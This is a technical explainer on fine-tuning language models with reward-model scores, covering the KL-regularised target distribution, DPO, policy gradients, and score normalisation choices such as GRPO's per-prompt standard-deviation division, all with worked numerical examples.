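# Fine-tuning language models with reward-model scores: weighted losses, preference pairs and their stability

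## What the update starts from: responses, scores and a target distribution

Fine-tuning with reward-model scores changes how a language model responds to prompts. The language model generates several responses to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores each one, and a training loss turns the scores into changes in the language model's probabilities. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Researchers have since devised many alternatives, some of which don't use reinforcement learning. Most of them aim at the same distribution over responses, and their differences are easier to follow once that distribution is defined.

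The policy is the language model being trained. It assigns probability π_θ(y|x) to response y given prompt x, where θ denotes the model's parameters. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed copy of the model, usually the checkpoint from which training starts.

### Log-probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

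log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_i log π_θ(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139. Long responses are improbable even when every token in them is likely, which is one reason training losses use logarithms and differences between them. Some methods, including the one in *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), divide the sum by the number of tokens to get an average, but the derivations below hold for the plain sum.

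Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises −log π_θ(y|x) over a set of chosen responses, giving every response and every token equal weight. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT in reinforcement learning terms as a policy update on responses from another source, with the credit for each token fixed at 1. The only way to mark a response as bad is to leave it out of the data. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the chosen responses must lower that of others, but the loss does not determine which.

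### Scores from human comparisons

A reward model supplies the missing grades. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, replacing the final layer that predicts tokens with a layer that outputs one number, the score r(x,y), for a prompt and a complete response. The training data are comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two scores to the probability of the choice:

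P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the comparisons, where y_w is the winner, y_l is the loser and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is ordinary logistic regression.

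If a reward model gives four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators will prefer A to B 73% of the time, A to C 88% and A to D 95%. Adding 100 to all four scores leaves their differences unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the training loss don't change either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this holds for any constant f(x), which can differ between prompts. Scores therefore have no natural zero. D's negative score doesn't make it a bad response, and a response that scores 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling all four would raise the predicted preference for A over B from 73% to 88%.

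Bradley-Terry is also a strong assumption about people. Swamy and colleagues use it for most of their analysis but concede that it is unreasonable when a dataset combines many annotators' judgments. Annotators often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects. A small score gap can therefore mean either that everyone finds two responses close or that people disagree sharply about which is better, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

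### The objective and its solution

The obvious thing to do with scores is to maximise their average. Korbak and colleagues explain why this fails: the policy with the highest average score puts all its probability on A and none on anything else. No flaw in the reward model is needed for this collapse, which would follow from a perfect one as well. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

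J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The KL divergence KL(p || q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of p and q. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues also justify the penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

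This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three lines. For a single prompt, leaving out x, write both terms as one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression in the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x), the partition function, and divide by it:

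π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Substituting π* back in gives the identity that *Retaining by Doing* (2025) states in this form:

J(π) = −β KL(π || π*) + β log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and it achieves the value β log Z(x). Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which leaves π* unchanged, so it does not matter here that the scores have no fixed zero.

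For the running example, suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible responses, the reference gives each a probability of 0.25, and β = 1. Then Z is the average of the four exponentials, 2.87.

| Response | Score r | exp(r) | π_ref | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −1.05 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −2.05 |

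The reference policy has an objective value of 0.50, its average score. A policy that always answers A has an average score of 2, but subtracting its divergence of log 4 ≈ 1.39 leaves 0.61. The target's objective value is log Z ≈ 1.05. A response gains probability only if its score is above β log Z, here 1.05, so B ends slightly below its reference probability even though its score is above the average of 0.5. Halving β to 0.5 sharpens the target to about 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.002, just as doubling every score would.

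The optimal policy depends on the reference policy as well as the scores. If the reference gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, whatever the response's score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. If the reference made D fifty times as likely as A, the score gap of 3 would multiply A's odds relative to D by e³ ≈ 20, and the optimal policy would still produce D about two and a half times as often as A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build on such cases to argue that direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model, matches RLHF only when the reference is good enough for the optimal policy to favour the preferred response. They are right that the optimal policy can favour the wrong response, but their claim about equivalence seems too strong. The algebra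 linking the two methods uses only the change in A's log-odds relative to D, which equals the score gap divided by β whichever response ends up more probable.

Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. This interpretation is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. A model can turn out badly because π* was the wrong target or because training didn't reach it, and the two problems have different remedies. Korbak and colleagues admit that their interpretation offers little help in choosing β.

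Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code, often drops the reference penalty by setting β = 0, as Qu and colleagues do. They show that a typical update on a group of sampled responses still moves the policy, to a first approximation, toward a score-tilted version of itself, with a temperature τ in place of β. Under exact updates, t rounds give a policy proportional to π_0(y) exp(t r(y)/τ), where π_0 is the starting model. This is the earlier formula with β replaced by τ/t, which shrinks every round, so in the limit only the top-scoring responses keep any probability.

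### Why the partition function is hard to compute

In the example, Z was a sum of four terms. For a real model, the sum includes every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. Each term also needs a reward-model score.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so sampling can estimate it, but the estimate becomes unreliable when β is small. With β = 1 and scores that follow a standard normal distribution, a hundred samples give Z with a typical error of about 13%. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that at β = 0.1, a common setting, the same distribution of scores requires about 10^40 samples for a usable estimate. Because of the exponential, the average at β = 0.1 comes almost entirely from responses scoring around ten standard deviations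 above the mean, and no sample of realistic size contains one. Real scores have limits that a normal distribution lacks, so the figure is only an illustration, but a few rare high scores can dominate an estimate of Z in practice as well.

### Four routes to the same target

The training methods differ in how they move π_θ towards π* without having π* to hand, and largely in how they get around Z.

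**Weighted supervised fine-tuning** minimises KL(π* || π_θ), often called the forward KL. Only one part of it depends on θ, namely −E_{y∼π*}[log π_θ(y|x)], which is the SFT loss on responses drawn from the target. Nobody can draw from the target directly. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, draw from the reference instead and correct for the difference with the weight π*/π_ref:

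−E_{y∼π_ref}[(exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)) log π_θ(y|x)]

The weights are always positive. Z(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it affects how much that prompt counts relative to other prompts but doesn't change the balance between A and D.

**Policy gradients** minimise KL(π_θ || π*), the reverse KL, which by the identity above is the same as maximising J. The expectation is now over the policy's own responses, and the direction of increase is

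E_{y∼π_θ}[(r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)]

The baseline b can be any constant, because ∇_θ log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The term β log Z(x) is such a constant, so it never has to be computed. If b is the mean score, responses that score below the mean get negative weights, and training makes them less likely. Responses sampled from another model need an importance ratio to correct for the difference in distribution. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines several loss functions in use for the KL part whose expected gradient is not the intended one.

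**Pairwise losses** start from the logarithm of the solution. Rearranged, it reads r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Subtracting this equation for one response from the same equation for another removes Z:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β [log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))]

Rafailov and colleagues put the right-hand side, with π_θ in place of π*, into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the result is the DPO loss.

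**Regression** uses a single response and minimises the squared difference between β log(π_θ/π_ref) and r − β log Z. Matrenok and colleagues call this the most straightforward regression objective the solution allows, but it is the only approach that needs the value of Z. One can transform the scores so that Z is known, or fit the score difference between two responses to the same prompt, where Z cancels.

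| Route | What training minimises | Numbers at the start (β = 1) | Role of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted SFT | KL(π* ‖ π_θ) | weights for A to D: 2.58, 0.95, 0.35, 0.13 | scales the whole prompt |
| Policy gradient | KL(π_θ ‖ π*) | weights for A to D: 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | absorbed by the baseline |
| Pairwise loss | error in the difference of two log-ratios | target differences: A−B 1, A−C 2, A−D 3 | cancels |
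| Regression | squared error in one log-ratio | targets for A to D: 0.95, −0.05, −1.05, −2.05 | must be known |

A response with a positive weight can still lose probability. Qu and colleagues derive the gradients of both divergences on a finite set of responses. Their formulas give the first step in the example if each response has its own adjustable logit (the unnormalised log-probability). Weighted SFT moves the logits in proportion to π* − π_θ, which is +0.39, −0.01, −0.16 and −0.22. The policy gradient moves them by +0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. B, with a weight of 0.95, therefore falls slightly under weighted SFT and rises under the policy gradient, although both methods eventually bring it to 0.24. An extreme score also affects the policy gradient more. If A scored 20 instead of 2, the weighted-SFT push on A could not exceed 0.75, the distance from 0.25 to 1, while the policy-gradient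 push would be 3.75.

The two directions of KL also affect the policy differently. The forward KL averages over the target and becomes very large if the policy assigns almost no probability to a response that the target favours, so minimising it spreads the policy out. The reverse KL averages over the policy, so it penalises producing a bad response much more than omitting a good one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in models trained on reasoning problems to the reverse direction. That can be only a partial explanation when β = 0, because the eventual target then contains only top-scoring responses, and a perfect fit in either direction would lack variety too.

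The discussion so far concerns the divergence between the policy and π*. The penalty inside J is a separate divergence, between the policy and π_ref, and reversing it changes the target itself, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains. With β KL(π_ref || π) as the penalty, the optimum in the example is about 0.64, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.07. A's probability is about the same as before, but D's has more than doubled. Papers that mention "forward" or "reverse" KL without naming the two distributions can mean either divergence.

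### When the routes share an optimum

The four losses have the same minimum only if the data cover all the responses that matter, the model can represent π*, and the labels agree with the scores. In practice none of these conditions holds fully.

Coverage is the easiest condition to break. Suppose the data contain A and B but not C or D. A pairwise loss is at its minimum when A is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.64 and 0.24 satisfy this, but so do 0.10 and 0.04, which leave 0.86 on the unscored responses C and D. Regression on A and B with the correct Z would determine both of their probabilities, but not how the remainder is split between C and D.

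When a model has too little capacity to match the target distribution exactly, the result depends on which divergence is minimised. If a model cannot tell A from D and must give them equal probability, minimising the forward KL gives each of them 0.34, which keeps A likely but makes D likely too. Minimising the reverse KL gives each 0.24 and raises B to 0.39. Both are correct solutions for their objectives. The same issue appears in theory for DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses the case in which the policy class is too small to represent the exact solution, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs an example in which RLHF finds a better policy than DPO even with exact optimisation.

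Always labeling the higher-scoring response as the winner overstates the preference that the scores imply. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 73% chance of beating B, but the labels record 100%. No finite difference between the responses' log-ratios produces a probability of 100%, so the pairwise loss keeps falling as the difference grows past the intended 1.

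RLHF and direct training on preferences can perform differently even when an experiment is carefully designed to meet the conditions for their equivalence. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods return equally good policies if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of functions and optimisation is exact. They then trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise posts, using the same starting checkpoint, human comparisons and DPO optimiser for both methods. Only the training pairs differed. One policy trained on the original human comparisons, and the other on pairs made by drawing 25 fresh responses per prompt and matching the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. GPT-4o judged the policy trained on fresh responses clearly better, although the reward model had seen no extra human data. Their preferred explanation is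 that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model learns more from the same comparisons than a policy does. As support, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples almost as well as a full-sized one. This evidence is suggestive for summarisation with small models, but weaker as a general explanation. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat the two methods as interchangeable just because their formulas share a π*.

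## Putting reward-model scores on a usable scale

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the target distribution π* unchanged but changes many training losses. Suppose the reward model had scored A, B, C and D 5, 4, 3 and 2 instead of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The gaps between responses would be the same, but at β = 1 the weights exp(r/β) would rise from 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37 to 148, 54.6, 20.1 and 7.39. A loss that used these weights directly would count the prompt e³ ≈ 20 times as heavily. Dividing each weight by the sum of the prompt's weights removes this factor.

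Most training code therefore transforms the scores before computing the loss. The table shows the common transformations applied to the running example. For the batch mean, we assume the batch also contains a second prompt whose responses score 5, 4, 3 and 2.

| Transformation | A | B | C | D | Removes | Distorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | nothing | nothing |
| Subtract the prompt's mean | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | the prompt's offset | shortens the average step slightly |
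| Subtract the leave-one-out mean | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2 | the prompt's offset | nothing on average |
| Subtract the batch mean | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | the batch's offset | mixes the prompt's level with response quality |
| Subtract the prompt's mean, divide by its σ | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | offset and spread | turns near-ties into large gaps |
| Subtract the prompt's mean, clip at ±1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | extreme values | can tie unequal responses |
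| Sigmoid of the centred score | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | extremes at both ends | shrinks gaps at both ends |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.97 | −1.70 | extremes at the top | shrinks gaps between good responses |

### Subtracting a mean

A constant baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged but affects the variance of its estimate. In the example with one adjustable logit per response, suppose the policy samples a single response. The variance of the gradient estimate, summed over the four logits, is 0.63 with the mean score of 0.5 as the baseline and 0.81 with no baseline. Adding 3 to all four scores wouldn't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, but with no baseline it would raise the variance to 9.8, about sixteen times the variance with the mean baseline.

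Centring removes the group's average score, so four excellent responses and four terrible ones can end up with identical numbers. This loses little information when the scores come from a reward model, because those scores are hard to compare across prompts anyway. It loses more when a checker marks answers right or wrong, since eight correct answers and eight wrong ones both become eight zeros, and neither group provides a training signal.

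The prompt's mean includes the score of the very response it judges, which makes it slightly too similar to that score. The leave-one-out mean averages only the other responses. For A it is (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, so A gets 2 instead of 1.5. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, works out, the two versions differ only by a constant factor. If a prompt has G responses with mean r̄, and b_i is the mean of all scores except r_i, then

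r_i − r̄ = ((G − 1)/G) (r_i − b_i)

The factor is 3/4 in the example, and a higher learning rate makes up for it. The factor matters only when group sizes vary, for instance because a filter has removed some responses. Responses in a group of two then get half the weight they would get with a leave-one-out baseline, and responses in a group of eight get seven eighths.

A batch mean is a riskier baseline. In the table it is 2, so A gets zero and B, C and D get negative numbers, while no response to the second prompt gets a negative number. These effects nearly cancel over many fresh samples because the batch mean is almost constant. They don't cancel in a single step, and a baseline of 2 raises the variance in the one-draw calculation from 0.63 to 2.3. With offline responses, the effects aren't guaranteed to cancel even on average, so the choice of baseline becomes part of the objective.

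*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes training a language model to expand search queries and documents so that a search system matches them better. Training barely helped when scores were normalised over the batch, and with one type of search system the result was worse than plain Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes this to query difficulty dominating the comparison between responses. Centring within each query worked best.

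### Dividing by a standard deviation

The standard deviation σ of the four scores is 1.12, and dividing the centred scores by it gives about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Code that uses G − 1 instead of G in the formula for σ gets 1.16 and 0.39 in place of 1.34 and 0.45.) The attraction is practical: every prompt, under any reward model, now produces numbers of the same size, so one learning rate suits them all. But the spread of the scores carries information, and removing it changes the target in a way that we can calculate exactly. Write m for the prompt's mean score. Then

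exp((r − m)/(σβ)) = exp(−m/(βσ)) · exp(r/(βσ))

The factor exp(−m/(βσ)) is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. What remains is the target for the original scores with βσ in place of β. The penalised objective gives the same answer. With standardised scores it is

E[(r − m)/σ] − β KL(π || π_ref) = (1/σ) [E[r] − βσ KL(π || π_ref)] − m/σ

Dividing by σ therefore does two things to a prompt. It replaces β with βσ, and it multiplies the gradient by 1/σ.

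Suppose that a prompt's four responses score 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01. At β = 1, the original scores give each response a normalised weight close to 0.25, which is sensible for a near-tie. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation of 0.011 lowers the effective β to 0.011 and changes the weights to 0.61, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04. Responses scoring 20, 10, 0 and −10 would get the same weights after division. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.01 means that annotators are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response 50.25% of the time. Division increases the gap to 0.89, which would raise the prediction to 71%.

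Dividing by σ amplifies errors in the reward model. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ only because the reward model is slightly wrong about each, σ measures only that error, and dividing by it produces pushes as large as those in the running example. The weaker pull towards the reference policy worsens this by letting the policy move further on those prompts.

Training code also computes σ from the current policy's responses, so the effective β drifts during training even when β is fixed. In the example, the effective β starts at 1.12, which gives a target where A has probability 0.61. A policy that reached this target would have a score standard deviation of 0.84, which implies a sharper target with A at 0.70. Repeating the calculation raises A's probability to 0.76, then 0.81, and on towards 1, whereas with undivided scores it stops at 0.64. This assumes very large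 groups. In a small group, A may be the only response drawn, in which case σ is zero, the scores have no effect and only the penalty acts.

A floor under σ limits the problem. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but it is too small to help with near-ties. Adding 0.1 instead would put the highest and lowest near-tied scores at about 0.13 and −0.13, while those in the running example would still be 1.23 and −1.23. A sensible floor is about the size of the reward model's typical error.

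Another remedy is to centre scores within each prompt but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If a batch contains the running example and the near-tied prompt, the batch σ is 0.79. A and D then get 1.90 and −1.90, while the near-tied extremes get only 0.02 and −0.02. The effective β is still β times a standard deviation, but it is the same for all prompts. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that scaling by one constant across a batch preserves convergence proofs, while a factor that varies from prompt to prompt breaks them. The drawback is that the batch σ depends on which prompts are in the batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the estimate is noisy in small minibatches and recommends computing it over a larger sample before splitting the data.

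### The dispute over GRPO

Dividing by the per-prompt σ became common through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, standardises their scores within the group, and uses each response's standardised score as the advantage of every token in that response.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the policy gradient should not include division by σ. When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ is smallest for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight. They called this a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes both the division by σ and GRPO's division of each response's loss by its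 length. In their test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter. Removing the length term should shorten wrong answers, and the test removed both terms together, so we can learn little from it about the effect of dividing by σ.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of the effect. Suppose k of G answers are correct, so that σ = √(k(G−k))/G. Let s̄₊ and s̄₋ be the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the wrong answers. Then

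GRPO update = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Dr. GRPO update = σ² (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

In a group of eight, σ is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.50 with four. If the difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ is the same in both groups, the group with one correct answer moves the policy 66% as far as the evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as far under Dr. GRPO. The bias is real but easy to overstate, because nearly unanimous groups produce smaller updates even when GRPO divides by σ.

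With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05, so an extra percentage point of success counts more than twice as much on a prompt solved 5% of the time as on one solved half the time. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection, they estimate that dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the gradient going to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts with one parameter each. GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them, which may make the division useful when the goal is to solve hard problems.

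Nearly unanimous groups are common enough for this to matter. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) counted them during training on problems with images, using 512 prompts with eight answers each. At the first step, 323 groups contained both right and wrong answers, and in 119 of these a single answer differed from the other seven. At step 60, this was true of 133 of the 306 mixed groups. The paper concludes that dividing by σ is structurally unstable, but the counts show only how often the large rescaling happens, not whether it does harm.

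In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of dividing by σ. Gradient ascent can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward near the current parameters is at most proportional to σ, so dividing by σ lengthens the steps where longer steps are safe. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts. Under these assumptions, GRPO has a better guarantee than training on undivided scores whenever the average σ is below 0.4.

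Both sides can be right, depending on whether the no-interference assumption holds. If training on one prompt never affects another, every prompt can eventually reach full accuracy, and the weighting of prompts affects only how quickly that happens. If prompts compete for the model's capacity, the weighting also affects which of them the model ends up solving. Ge and colleagues found that gradients for different prompts were nearly independent early in training and became more entangled later.

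Their experiments support per-prompt division in some conditions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics, per-prompt division was ahead of no division by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 iterations, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, per-prompt division, batch division and no division finished within one standard deviation of each other over three runs. Per-prompt division was ahead again when the larger model was trained on a harder set, but the held-out comparison at that size comes from only one run.

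Other experiments gave different results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and got better results with the prompt's mean and the batch σ than with the per-prompt σ. On easy problems, however, answers across the batch became so uniform that the batch σ fell close to zero and training became unstable, so dropping the division helped. On hard problems, dropping it made little difference. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalising within the minibatch, within the group or not at all. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which used a 1-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead is no larger than the difference between its two runs.

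For right-or-wrong rewards, then, the choice seems to matter modestly and to depend on the model and the data. One reason is that σ cannot get very small when a group contains both right and wrong answers. With eight answers it lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of 1.5. With reward-model scores, σ has no such lower limit, and dividing by it stretched the gaps in the near-tied prompt above ninetyfold. These analyses also leave out the reference penalty or set it aside. Division only reweights prompts when β = 0, but with a positive β it changes each prompt's target, even if prompts never interfere with each other. Results from mathematics training are therefore weak evidence that per-prompt division is safe with a reward model. Subtracting the prompt's mean and dividing by a batch σ seems the better default, because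 it leaves near-ties small.

### Score variance and learning speed

Per-prompt division is meant to fix the slow learning that occurs when the policy's typical responses all get similar scores, which makes the policy gradient small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. Cutting V by a factor of a thousand therefore raises the bound tenfold. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

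The theorem implies that the size of score gaps affects how fast the policy learns, even when the order of the scores stays the same. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 rank A to D as accurately as 2, 1, 0 and −1, but the policy learns from them far more slowly at the same learning rate. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while a very inaccurate one can improve it quickly because it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. They also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy, since gaps between responses that the policy never produces don't help it learn.

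To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B with leave-one-out advantages. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. They brought all of them to a common overall scale, so that larger numbers alone couldn't give a reward model higher variance.

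| Reward used for training | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% |
| Weaker model, half of the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64% |
| Weaker model, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 59% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with shrunken gaps improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did, even when progress was measured by ArmoRM's original scores. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the weaker models also worked better than training on ArmoRM itself, but with longer training, the gains from a weaker model levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. After one epoch, score variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in ArmoRM's score. The average of variance and accuracy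 had a higher correlation with the gain in ArmoRM's score, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built for this demonstration, so the exact values mean little.

A separate comparison of public reward models shows why high variance alone is a poor goal. Training with the reward model that had the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gain in that model's own score but not in ArmoRM's score, because the model was inaccurate.

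Standardising the scores for each prompt sets their variance to one, which enlarges small gaps and speeds up learning from them. This would probably help with the version of ArmoRM with shrunken gaps, since its small gaps all point in the right direction. The weaker models, however, ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, so many of their small gaps must point the wrong way, and enlarging those gaps also speeds up learning from the mistakes. Whether to divide by σ depends on how reliable small score differences are, which one can check by having people or a stronger reward model judge a sample of near-ties.

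### Clipping and squashing

Centring and division both handle extreme scores badly. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives A a score of 20 instead of 2. The mean rises to 5 and the centred scores become 15, −4, −5 and −6, so training now pushes B down strongly even though its score hasn't changed. Dividing by σ gives 1.73, −0.46, −0.58 and −0.69. This limits A, since no standardised score in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1), but B stays negative, and B, C and D end up with nearly equal scores.

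Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself, and the result depends on whether the code clips before or after centring. Clipping the original scores at ±3 gives 3, 1, 0 and −1, which become 2.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75 after centring. B is positive again, and the scores sum to zero. Centring first and then clipping at ±5 gives 5, −4, −5 and −5, so C and D tie and the scores sum to −9.

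Clipping after centring has the same side effect on right-or-wrong rewards. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compare advantage formulas by the total weight that each gives to successes and to failures. With plain centring the two totals are equal. If one answer in eight is correct and the limit is 0.5, clipping cuts the total for successes from 0.109 to 0.063 and leaves the total for failures at 0.109. The clipped loss then spends more effort suppressing wrong answers than reinforcing right ones. (A limit on the exponential weights themselves is a separate device, which belongs with weighted losses.)

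A sigmoid compresses scores smoothly instead of cutting them off. The results lie between 0 and 1, so the target cannot raise one response's odds relative to another by more than a factor of exp(1/β), or 2.7 at β = 1. In the original example, applying the sigmoid to the centred scores changes the target from 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 to 0.33, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.18. Much of that flattening comes from the smaller range of the scores, and a lower β can reverse it, but it does not remove the compression at the two ends.

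The log-sigmoid has a neater interpretation. If c is a comparison score, then σ(r − c), where σ is now the logistic function, is the Bradley-Terry probability that a response beats one scoring c. Using log σ(r − c) as the score gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(y beats a response scoring c)^(1/β)

With c = 0.5 and β = 1, this makes the target 0.41, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.09. Raising A's score to 20 lifts its probability only to 0.46, because its chance of winning cannot exceed one, whereas the plain exponential would give A nearly all the probability. The slope of the log-sigmoid is one minus the probability of winning, which is 0.18 at A and 0.82 at D. Score gaps between good responses therefore shrink more than gaps between bad ones, which keep most of their size. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so an absurdly low score can still have a large effect.

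Both functions need a sensible c. Applying the sigmoid directly to scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2 gives 0.993, 0.982, 0.953 and 0.881, which shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.20 to 0.01 only because of the offset. The current group's mean is a fragile choice because an outlier shifts it. With A at 20, the mean is 5, and B, C and D all fall below 0.02. A fixed c for each prompt, such as the average score of responses from the reference policy, prevents A's outlier from changing the values of B, C and D.

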